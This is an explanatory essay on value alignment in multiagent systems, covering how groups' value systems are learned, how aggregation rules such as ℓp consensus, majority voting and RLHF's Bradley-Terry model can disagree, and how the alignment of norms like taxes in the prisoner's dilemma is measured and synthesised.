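A designer of a multiagent system usually has too many users to model each one separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns one grounding for all agents and sorts them into clusters, with one set of weights per cluster. Each agent compares pairs of runs and says which is better on each value and which it prefers overall. The algorithm alternates between assigning each agent to the cluster that best predicts its answers and adjusting the grounding and the weights. Meanwhile, it learns a policy for each cluster and keeps asking the agents about runs that these policies produce.

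These extra questions were essential. An earlier version of the algorithm learned only from a fixed set of comparisons. On new comparisons in the firefighter simulation, it predicted about 86% of the agents' judgements on each value and 91% of their overall preferences, but the policies trained on its grounding were useless. A policy that maximises a learned score tends to move into situations that the comparisons never covered, where the score may be badly wrong.

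With the extra questions, the algorithm predicted about 97% of overall preferences and 95% or more of the judgements on each value. The simulated society had 15 firefighters with five value systems between them. The algorithm found four clusters in eight of its ten runs and five in the other two. A second simulation had 28 cars with 14 value systems between them, and the cars weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The algorithm found four to six clusters in this simulation and predicted 91% of overall preferences, but only 75% of the judgements about comfort.

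The policies were close to the best available, but often not optimal. In the firefighter simulation, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that 47% of the clusters' policies lay on the true Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one value without getting worse on another, compared with 41% for the best competing method. All the agents in both 2026 papers were programs built to have weights of the assumed kind. The group has tried its approach on real people's data only for one-off decisions.

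The shared grounding is the assumption most likely to fail outside a simulation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point to medicine as a field where people largely agree on what values mean, and accept that a multicultural society may not. They measure agreement by coherence, which is the share of individual judgements that the common grounding reproduces, averaged over agents. If two members of a ten-person mutual-aid group counted hours and the other eight counted favours, and the two methods disagreed on a quarter of the comparisons, a grounding based on favours would still have a coherence of 0.95. The designer might take the missing 0.05 for noise, when it is in fact two people with a different idea of fairness. (How to combine the views of such people is a separate problem.)

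### What behaviour leaves open

If someone always chooses option *a*, an observer can't tell from those choices whether they prefer *b* to *c*. Comparisons solve this problem, which is one reason Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use them for the grounding.

A deeper problem remains even when the observer sees every choice a person would ever make. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann set it out in 2018, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. For example:

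A driver who takes the congested route through the centre every morning either prefers that route and plans well, or prefers the highway and can't break a habit.

A person's behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. A perfect planner who maximises a reward *R* behaves exactly like a perverse planner who minimises −*R*. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the second is hardly more complicated than the first. To infer what people want, the observer has to assume something about how they depart from rationality, and can't derive that assumption from their behaviour alone.

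People can also have sensible reasons for acting against their values. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because her manager told her to. They think people often make such short-term compromises and return to their values later. An algorithm with data only from those negotiations would infer that she cares little about honesty.

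Later work has answered part of this. If people compare options accurately, their comparisons determine the grounding as precisely as any choice requires, and a theorem by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gives the conditions under which this holds. For the weights, though, they assume that agents choose rationally according to their values. They also conjecture that training data will be fairly easy to get in the real world by observing people's optimal behaviour. That seems optimistic, because it is hard to know which behaviour is optimal. Asking people directly helps, but answering is also behaviour, and people may say what sounds respectable. Any statement of what has been proved should therefore include the assumption of rationality alongside the assumptions about the environment.

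### Duties, rights and reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would leave out much of what their values contain, and that people may hold values they can't weigh on a single scale. They would instead have the people concerned negotiate normative standards that suit each AI system's social role, and align the system with those standards. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their consequentialism eventually commits them to values that can be measured against each other.

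In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) explain more exactly what a preference might miss. Metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what judgements about right, good or justified action have in common, separates several families of concepts. Evaluative concepts such as "good" and "better" come in degrees, while deontic concepts such as "right", "forbidden" and "required" either apply to an action or don't. "Justified" and "appropriate" describe whether a response fits the situation. Reasons count for or against an action without settling whether to take it.

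They illustrate this with someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. The person must save the child, but the promise remains a reason to go to dinner, which is why the person owes the friend an apology despite having done the right thing.

A preference over states can't express much of this. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma both defect and get 3 each, but in one version they had promised each other to cooperate. If the states record only payoffs, both versions end in the same state, so they must get the same score.

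The usual reply is to score actions as well as states, so that breaking a promise can carry a penalty whatever it leads to. The models of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues already score each action in each state. Their value of "professionalism" largely concerns actions, since it covers whether a firefighter prepares the equipment before tackling the fire as well as whether the fire goes out.

Scoring actions can make a duty close to absolute. Nobody can score more than 90 in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, so if breaking a promise carries a penalty of 100, no player who maximises its score would choose to break one. Risk is harder to handle. If a move has a 1% chance of breaking the promise, the expected penalty is 1, and the player will make that move for an extra payoff of 2. Most people think this way about a dinner appointment, but they may not about a right not to be killed. A designer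 who wants to rule out such trades needs a constraint that holds whatever the payoff.

Knoks and Slavkovik raise another difficulty for agents with a single reward function. Most actions are good in some respects and bad in others, but one number per action can represent only one respect. Keeping a separate score for each value partly addresses this. If saving the child scores 100 for protecting life and −5 for keeping promises, a system that stores both numbers can still find the reason for an apology, which it couldn't do from the total of 95 alone.

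A score on states and actions cannot capture why the agent acted. Suppose one person gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, and another gives the same amount to look good. The states and actions are identical, but in Knoks and Slavkovik's terms only the first person gets things right. The operator of an auction probably doesn't need this distinction, since its users mostly care about what the other bidders do. It matters more when a system has to justify a decision to the person affected, because "it maximised the reward" is a poor explanation for that person.

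The distinction between "good" and "forbidden" matters even in the auction, because it determines which kind of guarantee the designer needs. If keeping sealed bids secret is a duty, the guarantee must hold on every run, but if privacy is only something to promote, a guarantee about its average is enough.

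## Combining the values of many people

Members of a group rarely agree on what they want from a system, but a proof needs a single specification. Someone therefore has to choose an aggregation rule, a formula that combines each person's scores into one judgment for the group. Reasonable rules can differ on whether the same change is good or bad for the group.

### Values first or people first

Sierra and colleagues give a change a score between −1 and 1 for one person and one value at a time. To get a single score for a group and a set of values, a designer has to combine these scores across people and values. The designer can work out each person's overall preference and then combine those preferences across people, or work out the group's preference on each value and then combine those preferences across values.

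Suppose a building is getting a new door-entry system. Ana thinks it will keep burglars out but record too much about the residents, so she scores it +0.8 on security and −0.4 on privacy. Ben thinks it is easy to break into but records less than the old one, so he scores it −0.4 on security and +0.8 on privacy. If the designer uses arithmetic means throughout, the result is +0.2 whether the scores are averaged across people first or across values first, because both orders amount to adding the same four numbers and dividing by four.

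Suppose the designer doesn't want a gain on one value to make up for a loss on another, so she takes the worst score across values but still averages over people. If she combines the values first, Ana's and Ben's worst scores are both −0.4, so the average is −0.4. If she combines the people first, the averages are +0.2 on security and +0.2 on privacy, so the worst score is +0.2. Whether the new system is aligned with the residents' values therefore depends on which she combines first.

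This happens because averaging over people first lets Ben's gain in privacy cancel Ana's loss before the designer looks for losses. With these two operations, that order never gives the lower result, so a designer who wants a favourable verdict could choose it. The stricter order, which looks for losses before averaging over people, makes sense if the aim is to protect each resident.

Majority votes have the same problem. Suppose three people judge whether a change promotes security, privacy and fairness. The first thinks it promotes only security and privacy, the second only security and fairness, and the third none of them. If each person casts one overall vote, the change passes, because two of the three think it promotes most of the values. If they vote on each value separately, only security gets a majority, so the change fails on two of the three values. Sierra and colleagues leave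 open which aggregation function is best.

### A scale from the median to the midpoint

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, offer a whole family of rules with one adjustable parameter. Each person's value system consists of judgements and preferences. A judgement is a number from −1 to 1 for how far performing an action, or not performing it, promotes a value. A preference is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the person favours one value over another, with 0.5 for indifference. The consensus is the set of numbers *x*ⱼ that minimises the distance

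(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢⱼ − *x*ⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s number for entry *j*, *w*ᵢ is that person's weight, and *p* is at least 1. Lera-Leri and colleagues solve this problem once for the judgements and once for the preferences. Statisticians call the problem ℓₚ-regression and have fast algorithms for it.

The parameter *p* controls how much large disagreements count. At *p* = 1 the rule minimises the sum of the distances, and the consensus is the median. At *p* = 2 the consensus is the mean. As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest distance matters, and the consensus for a single entry is the midpoint between the two most extreme people. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the *p* = 1 case utilitarian and the infinite case egalitarian.

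Suppose three people's preferences for privacy over security are 0, 0 and 0.9. The median is 0, the mean is 0.3, the consensus at *p* = 3 is about 0.37, and the midpoint of the extremes is 0.45. The median gives two people exactly what they want and leaves the third 0.9 away. The midpoint leaves everyone 0.45 away and raises the total distance from 0.9 to 1.35. If a thousand people were at 0 instead of two, the mean would fall to about 0.001, but the midpoint would still be 0.45. One person would have as much influence on the midpoint as the other thousand combined, and would have a reason to exaggerate.

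The labels are only approximate. Minimising the total distance maximises total welfare only if each person's welfare falls in proportion to their distance from the consensus, and at the same rate for everyone.

To illustrate the method, Lera-Leri and colleagues applied it to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They treated each country as one member of the group, and took the share of its people who call religion important as its preference for religiosity over permissiveness. The journal version, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, gives the consensus for four values of *p*:

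| *p* | Equal weights | Weights by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, permissiveness ranks first at *p* = 2 and religiosity ranks first at *p* = 3. At *p* = ∞ the weights have no effect, and the result of 0.58 is the midpoint between the values for Czechia (0.22) and Georgia (0.94), which together have about 2% of the total population. The other 32 countries' values could be anywhere in that range without changing the result.

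The result also depends on who counts as a member. The 0.495 in the table is roughly the share of all residents who call religion important. If each resident counted as a member with a preference of 1 or 0, the median would be 0 instead of 0.444, because slightly more than half said no.

At infinity, the rule may not give a unique answer. The 2022 paper reports 0.234 for how far divorce accords with permissiveness and the 2024 paper reports 0.159, apparently from the same survey figures. Both can be correct, because the formula depends only on the largest distance across all the judgements. The countries disagree most about adoption by homosexual couples, where their scores on permissiveness run from −0.85 to 0.70, so any consensus is at least 0.775 away from some country. Any number from −0.01 to 0.32 for divorce keeps every country within that distance. A specification that relied on the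 divorce score would need a way to choose among these values.

The 2024 paper also covers 795 participants from a Dutch municipality who had divided points among six energy policies and explained their choices. Both ends of the scale, *p* = 1 and *p* = ∞, gave almost no guidance on which values each policy served. Each participant's data marked a value as 1 if it was relevant to a policy and 0 if it wasn't. No value was relevant to any policy for more than about 45% of participants, so the consensus at *p* = 1 was 0 for every value and policy. At *p* = ∞ it was always 0.5, and all five values tied for importance. A designer who adopted that ranking could prove that any policy avoids putting a less important value before a more important one, because all the values rank equally.

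Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the consensus changes with *p* and find the value of *p* at which it is equally far from the consensuses at the two ends of the range. That value was near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. The plot is informative, but a decision-maker who sees the results before choosing *p* can pick the result they prefer and then find a principle to justify it. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) combines several values of *p*, using weights that keep *p* = 1 from dominating, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

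### A consensus that nobody holds

Combining judgements and preferences separately causes a different problem. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes two people who both rank security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. Security also ranks first in the consensus, but the consensus interpretation of it may be one that neither person accepts.

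Averaging people's weights and judgements separately can even reverse a unanimous verdict. Suppose a town is considering closing a street to cars. A shopkeeper gives trade a weight of 0.9 and access 0.1, and scores the closure +0.6 on trade and −1 on access. A wheelchair user gives access 0.9 and trade 0.1, and scores the closure +0.6 on access and −1 on trade. Each person's weighted scores add up to 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.44, so both favour the closure. But the average weight on each value is 0.5 and the average judgement is −0.2, so the consensus score is −0.2, against the closure.

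Abia and colleagues suggest choosing the value system whose ranking of actions differs least from the members' own rankings. They note that such a tailored method still needs research and that the formal properties of ℓₚ-regression on value systems are largely unstudied.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine two or more people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The rule must produce a complete and consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit. If everybody ranks *x* above *y*, the group must do so too, and the group's order of *x* and *y* must depend only on how people order those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which the group's ranking always follows one particular person's, satisfies these conditions.

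Majority voting fails on consistency. Suppose that three people rank their values as follows:

- security, privacy, fairness
- privacy, fairness, security
- fairness, security, privacy

Suppose that in a group of three people, two rank security above privacy, two rank privacy above fairness, and two rank fairness above security. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they give no consistent ranking that a system could be proven to follow.

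Average ranks also fail because removing one value from the list can reverse the order of two others. Suppose three people rank cost first, nature second and leadership third, and two others rank nature first, leadership second and cost third. The average position is 1.6 for nature and 1.8 for cost, so nature wins. If the designer drops leadership from the list, the averages become 1.6 for nature and 1.4 for cost, and cost wins, though nobody has changed their mind about either. The Dutch ranking at *p* = 2 is an average of this kind.

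Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, can go against the majority's preference among the same five people. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and the developer fits a reward function to their answers, usually with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. This model uses the same exponential formula that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use for comparisons of routes. If all five people compare every pair, the fitted rewards rank the alternatives by how many comparisons each wins, which is 7 for nature, 6 for cost and 2 for leadership. Nature gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers cost to either alternative.

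*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this model and broad generalisations of it fail basic axioms. One axiom is that a unanimous preference must prevail. Another is that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the result must be that ranking. The paper studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. Changing a weight to fit one comparison changes the rewards of many other outputs, so a better overall fit can reverse a preference that everybody shares.

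These results rule out particular methods of combining feedback, but other methods do better. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that Ge and colleagues obtained the guarantees by adapting a voting rule to the linear setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley-Terry-Luce model, but does not guarantee that they hold.

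Each way around Arrow's theorem drops one of its premises, and Nash learning from human feedback drops the requirement that the result be a ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* notes that this method matches an old voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns probabilities to the alternatives so that none of them would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. The lottery puts each value first a third of the time for the three people whose preferences run in a circle, and always puts cost first for the five people above. A designer can prove properties of such a lottery, though residents may not want chance to decide whether security outranks privacy.

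A designer can also restrict the preferences that the rule has to handle. Suppose that residents vote on a tax rate, and each has a favourite and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. The median favourite then wins or ties against every other rate in a majority vote. This result relies on the choice being a single number. If residents also disagree about how to spend the money, majority votes can again go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

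Researchers usually describe people's preferences among values as rankings, but a designer can instead ask for cardinal scores, which record how strongly people prefer one thing to another. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) points out that Arrow's theorem assumes that different people's preferences can't be compared, and that this assumption may not apply to AI systems. Averaging the scores respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two options without reference to a third.

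Averaging people's scores requires assuming that they all use the same scale. If Ana scores a change +0.4 and Ben scores it −0.3, the average is positive. But if Ben is cautious and halves all his scores, his real score is −0.6 and the average is negative. We can't tell from the scores alone whether he does this.

### When comparable scores don't help

Eckersley is more worried about theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He draws mainly on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of these theorems concerns complete and transitive orderings of populations, and its conditions lead in a circle. Start with ten people who each have a welfare of 90:

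1. Raise the ten people to 91 and add 1,000 people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Nobody loses, so the result is no worse.
2. Give all 1,010 people a welfare of 2 instead. The condition on inequality is that this is at least as good if the worse-off group is large enough. Suppose that 1,000 is enough.
3. Raise everybody from 2 to 3. This is better.
4. The last condition is that at least one population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare. If the original ten people are such a population, they are at least as good as the 1,010 people at 3.

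The first three steps imply that the final population is better than the original ten, and the fourth contradicts this. So no complete ranking of populations satisfies all four conditions. Even one person who accepts all four faces the same contradiction, so disagreement between people isn't the cause. Learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't avoid the contradiction if the learned ranking is still complete.

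This theorem applies only to systems whose rules influence who exists. Eckersley has in mind autonomous weapons and software that allocates medical resources. An online platform faces a milder version of the problem if its rules affect how many people join. Maximising total satisfaction favours a huge membership that barely benefits, while maximising the average favours turning away everyone but the most satisfied.

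Some philosophers accept that enough barely worthwhile lives can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build this view into an AI system while people disagree so much about it. He would have the system leave some comparisons open. At least two must stay open, because if only one did, the others would settle it by transitivity.

Alternatively, the system can attach a probability to each comparison. Every complete ordering breaks at least one of the *n* conditions in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/*n*. With four conditions, at least one has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. The system also needs a fallback for when it can't decide, such as asking for supervision, doing nothing or choosing at random, but Eckersley finds none of these ideal.

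### Several agreements, bargains and open choices

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, allow several agreements instead of a single consensus. Each person reports a value system and a limit on how far they would move from it. The algorithm connects people whose value systems are within each other's limits, then adjusts those value systems step by step until each group reaches an agreement.

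In one example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The formula makes friends who care more about safety harder to move from their ratings, and a single agreement among all four would be about 3.1. If nobody will move more than 2.5 points, the friend who chose 7 stays out and the other three agree on about 2.5.

On the Dutch and European data, this method gave individuals substantially higher utilities than a single consensus did, partly because an agreement can fit a smaller group more closely, and can fit a group of one perfectly. Separate agreements work well if people can live under separate rules, as with the privacy settings of an app. *Position* (2024), a roadmap to pluralistic alignment, similarly proposes that language models could present a range of reasonable answers or adopt a particular perspective on request. But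 Ana and Ben share a front door, so they still need a single door-entry system.

The Nash bargaining solution picks a single result by maximising the product of people's gains over what they would get without an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that without an agreement both players defect and get 3 each. Mutual cooperation gives them 6 each, so the product of their gains is (6 − 3) × (6 − 3) = 9. Tossing a coin for who gets to defect alone gives them 4.5 each on average, and a product of 2.25. Doubling all of β's payoffs would double every product and leave the choice unchanged, so the method doesn't require comparing α's units with β's.

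However, the result depends heavily on what each person would get without an agreement. Two people dividing 10 units will take 5 each if both would otherwise get nothing, but if one of them would otherwise get 4, that person takes 7. Economists also seem to disagree about whether this solution is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian one, judging by the titles of two articles that *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) cites.

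Finally, a designer can rule out an option only if some alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and let people choose among the remaining, Pareto-optimal options. In the prisoner's dilemma, this removes mutual defection but keeps mutual cooperation and the outcomes in which one player gets 9 and the other gets nothing.

### Who may choose the rule

A proof that a system is aligned with a group holds relative to a rule for aggregating the members' values, so the claim should state that rule, the order of aggregation, the weights and who counts as a member. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as establishing fair principles for incorporating people's diverse values. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues ask which people should give input, as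 well as how to combine it.

One hope is that everybody would accept the same rule if they thought about it impartially. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts how John Harsanyi and John Rawls both made this argument, but Harsanyi thought that people would agree to add up everyone's utility, and Rawls that they would agree to favour the worst-off. Axioms can narrow the dispute. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) derives the utilitarian and egalitarian rules from four shared axioms and one of two versions of a fifth, but people still have to choose between the versions.

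Abia and colleagues leave the choice of *p* to a decision-maker, and their examples show how much power that gives. In a participatory budget, where residents vote on how to spend public money, an egalitarian rule could help fund ramps that few people need but that matter greatly to them. Abia and colleagues recommend a utilitarian rule if a small group only wants to sabotage the process. But the formula represents both groups only as people far from the consensus, so somebody has to make a political decision beforehand about which of them deserves more influence.

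The operator of a voluntary service can probably choose the rule for combining members' values, if members can easily leave and the operator publishes the rule before collecting anyone's scores. A city can't rely on residents leaving, so it needs authority from elected representatives or from the people affected. Open participation alone is a weak basis for that authority. Paris runs one of the most successful participatory budgets, but Abia and colleagues report that only about 6.5% of the population took part in 2023, and some studies suggest that participants in such schemes tend to be wealthier.

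Citizens' assemblies let people reach voluntary compromises, but they are slow and vulnerable to groupthink, and they may give different answers to the same question. If people instead vote on a rule for combining their values, they need another rule for counting those votes, and choosing that rule by vote requires yet another. Groups usually stop this regress with a procedure that nearly everyone can tolerate, such as a two-thirds majority for changing the rules.

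Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference. With equal weights, religiosity came first at every value of *p* that Lera-Leri and colleagues report. A designer who can prove that a system is aligned under every rule that the affected people seriously propose doesn't have to pick one. With weights by population, the order reversed. When the result depends on the rule like this, the designer has to say who chose the rule and why they had the right to choose it.

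## Choosing the norms of a system and measuring their alignment

After a group agrees on how to combine its members' values, the designer must find norms that serve those values. An operator who can't see how participants make decisions can still compare the states that two candidate norms lead to, and Sierra and colleagues express this comparison as a number.

### The degree of alignment

Sierra and colleagues apply a norm to their model of the world and consider the paths through the altered world. A path is a sequence of transitions in which each transition starts from the state where the previous one ended. Every transition has a preference Prfᵥ(*s*, *s*′), the number from −1 to 1 for how much better *s*′ is than *s* with respect to a value *v*. The degree of alignment of a norm *n* with *v* is the average of these numbers over every transition of every path:

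Algnₙ,ᵥ = Σₚ Σ₍ₛ,ₛ′₎ Prfᵥ(*s*, *s*′) / Σₚ length(*p*)

The result also lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means that states tend to improve with respect to *v* under the norm. The score depends on one agent's preferences, although a designer can use a group's combined preferences in the same formula. Subtracting one norm's score from another's gives their relative alignment.

Listing every path soon becomes impractical. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds allow more than a million paths. Sierra and colleagues therefore fix the length of the paths and sample them at random.

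### Three taxes on the prisoner's dilemma

Their example compares three norms for the repeated game. The first imposes no tax. The second is an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. The last takes a third of every gain. The table shows what the players keep, with α's gain first.

| | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
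| **Both cooperate** | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Only β defects** | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Only α defects** | 9, 0 | 4, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Both defect** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

On one path, α always cooperates and β defects in five of the ten rounds. Without a tax, α ends with 30 and β with 75. The inequality, which is the difference divided by the larger gain, is 45/75 = 0.600. Under the incremental tax, they end with 15 and 35, and the inequality is 20/35 = 0.571. Under the one-third tax, they end with 20 and 50, and the inequality is 30/50 = 0.600, the same as without a tax.

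The simplest of the paper's four measures of equality scores a transition by how much inequality falls. When we add these changes along a path, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the inequality at the start minus the inequality at the end. Both players start with nothing, so the formula divides zero by zero there, and we set the starting inequality to 0. Dividing the difference by the ten rounds gives −0.0600 with no tax, −0.0571 with the incremental tax and −0.0600 with the one-third tax.

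The incremental tax is the best aligned with equality, by 0.0029, but its score is still negative. The players start out perfectly equal, so no norm can score above zero, and the score only measures how much equality a norm fails to preserve. The score also depends on how long the game lasts. If the players kept the same proportions over a hundred rounds, the final inequality would be the same, but the scores would move closer to zero, to about −0.006.

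The score also doesn't measure what the players lose. The incremental tax cuts their total gain from 105 to 50, because the model doesn't return the money to anyone. If the operator collected the same 55 units and gave half to each player, α would have 42.5 and β 62.5. The inequality would fall to 0.32 and the total would stay at 105. A designer who compared only the three norms in the table would not consider this redistribution.

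Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 paths of ten rounds for various combinations of players. In most of these, one player always made the same move and the other chose at random. They also tried four readings of equality from α's point of view:

- more equality is better
- more equality is better, provided that α doesn't lose by it
- more gain for α is better, provided that equality doesn't suffer
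- more gain for α is better, whatever happens to equality

The incremental tax was best on the first reading whenever one player's move was fixed. On the two compromise readings, the incremental tax was best if β always defected, and otherwise the norms tied. For an α that cared only about its own gain, having no tax was always best or tied for best. When both players chose at random, the paper reports a tie on every reading, reasoning that such play leads to an egalitarian society.

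Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. A one-third tax multiplies every gain by two thirds, and this factor cancels out of all four formulas, so the tax should always tie with no tax. Yet the paper ranks no tax higher in some of the cases where α cares only about its own gain. The tie reported for random players is also doubtful. Ten rounds of coin-tossing leave an average inequality of about 0.28 without a tax and 0.23 with the incremental tax, a bigger gap than on the path above. The program's treatment of the starting state may explain some of this. When only one player chooses, there are just 1,024 paths, so a complete count would settle those cases.

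None of the taxes gives a self-interested player a reason to cooperate. Under the incremental tax, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player facing a defector gets 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. In the repeated game, this tax also removes an existing reason to cooperate. Without a tax, an agent whose partner copies its last move does best to cooperate if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Under the incremental tax, defecting forever is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating forever, however much the agent values the future. The one-third tax leaves that threshold unchanged. The experiment couldn't detect these effects because random players don't respond to incentives.

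### When the agents have values of their own

A measure of alignment can account for agents' choices by letting each agent choose the strategy that best serves its own value. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) define an alignment equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which no agent can raise its own degree of alignment by changing only its own strategy. This is like a Nash equilibrium with degrees of alignment in place of payoffs, and different agents can have different values.

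They apply it to the same game without taxes, again over ten rounds. An agent that values personal gain scores −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 in each round for gaining 0, 3, 6 or 9. An agent that values equality scores each round by the resulting state:

1 − 2|*x*′ − *y*′| / (*x*′ + *y*′)

Here *x*′ and *y*′ are the two players' accumulated gains. Unlike the measure in the tax experiment, this one gives 1 for every round that leaves the players equal, so a system whose players start out equal can score highly if they stay equal.

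Suppose each player can choose only a fixed probability of cooperating. If both value their own gain, they never cooperate. If one values gain and the other equality, they also never cooperate, because the selfish player defects whatever the other does and the egalitarian defects too to keep the outcome equal. If both cooperated, the outcome would be just as equal and the selfish player would gain more.

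Montes and Sierra report that any pair of equal cooperation probabilities is an equilibrium for two egalitarians. This is true if both always cooperate or both never do, but not in general. If α and β both cooperate 90% of the time, the first round is unequal with probability 0.18. If α always cooperates while β stays at 90%, this probability falls to 0.10, and α's expected score is also higher in the later rounds.

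The results are more encouraging when α can respond to what β does. If α values equality and copies β's previous move, a β that cooperates with probability *q* earns an average of 3 + 3*q* per round after the first, so even a selfish β chooses to always cooperate. If α values gain instead, both end up defecting, whatever β values. The cooperative result depends on β being limited to a fixed *q*, however. If it could choose its move round by round, a selfish β would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when α can no longer respond.

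Montes and Sierra leave open the question of when an alignment equilibrium exists. Any claim about every alignment equilibrium is trivially true of a system that has none, so a designer who wants to prove such a claim should first check that one exists.

### Searching for the best norms

So far the designer has had a short list of norms to compare. Norm synthesis instead searches automatically for the norms with the highest degree of alignment. In Montes and Sierra's *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021), the designer describes the system's states, writes norms with adjustable numbers, and supplies a formula for each value. An optimisation algorithm then looks for the numbers that score best in simulation.

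The example is a society of 200 agents whose starting wealth is random, between 0 and 100. In each round the system ranks them into five equal groups by wealth, and each agent pays its group's tax rate on everything it owns. The taxes go into a fund, which grows by 5%, and the system pays it back to the groups in set shares. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The system catches each of them with a set probability, which can't exceed one half, and charges a fine on top of the tax. The search must set twelve numbers: five tax rates, five shares, the probability of detection and the fine.

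Montes and Sierra score only the state after ten rounds. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure that is 0 when everybody has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Fairness, which here means that evaders end up poor, is twice the share of evaders in the poorest group, minus 1.

They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the best ones. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) extended the work to searches that target both values together. The table combines their results.

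| Norms chosen to maximise | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (wealth stays as it was) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality tax every group between 20% and 35% and redistribute the money roughly evenly. Under these norms, the system catches each evader 44% of the time, close to the limit of 50%, and the fine is 61%. Yet in a sample run, most of the evaders became the richest members of the society. The norms for fairness take 72% and 66% from the two richest groups and give the largest share, 42%, to the middle group. Montes and Sierra explain that evaders who escape detection rise into the rich groups, so the system takes money from everyone there. Many agents who paid their taxes also end up poorer. The fairness formula measures only where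 the evaders end up, so these losses don't lower the score, though the agents who paid might not consider the result fair.

The search stops as soon as it finds norms that score above 0.9, so the "optimal" norms, which score 0.95 and 0.93, aren't necessarily the best possible. More importantly, the agents don't respond to the norms. Evaders try to evade whatever the fine, and the others pay whatever the rate, even though someone who loses 72% of their wealth in every round has a strong reason to start evading. Montes and Sierra left out such reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the optimal norms to depend on how agents reason and on how many agents of each kind there are.

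The paper uses the Shapley value from game theory to measure how much each norm contributes to a score. A norm's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that norm is switched on, taken over all the orders in which the norms could be switched on one at a time. These values add up to the total improvement over the state in which nothing changes. For equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61, detection for 0.07, redistribution for 0.03 and fines for 0.01. For fairness, the tax rates contribute the least, 0.19, and each of the other three norms contributes between 0.42 and 0.46.

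A norm with zero credit can still have an effect. In the system that maximises the product of the two values, the tax rates get 0.00, even though they go as high as 79%. A norm can get zero because it helps in some combinations of norms and does harm in others. Montes and Sierra prove that zero credit means no effect if adding a norm never lowers the score. Of the three systems they tested for this condition, only the one for equality meets it.

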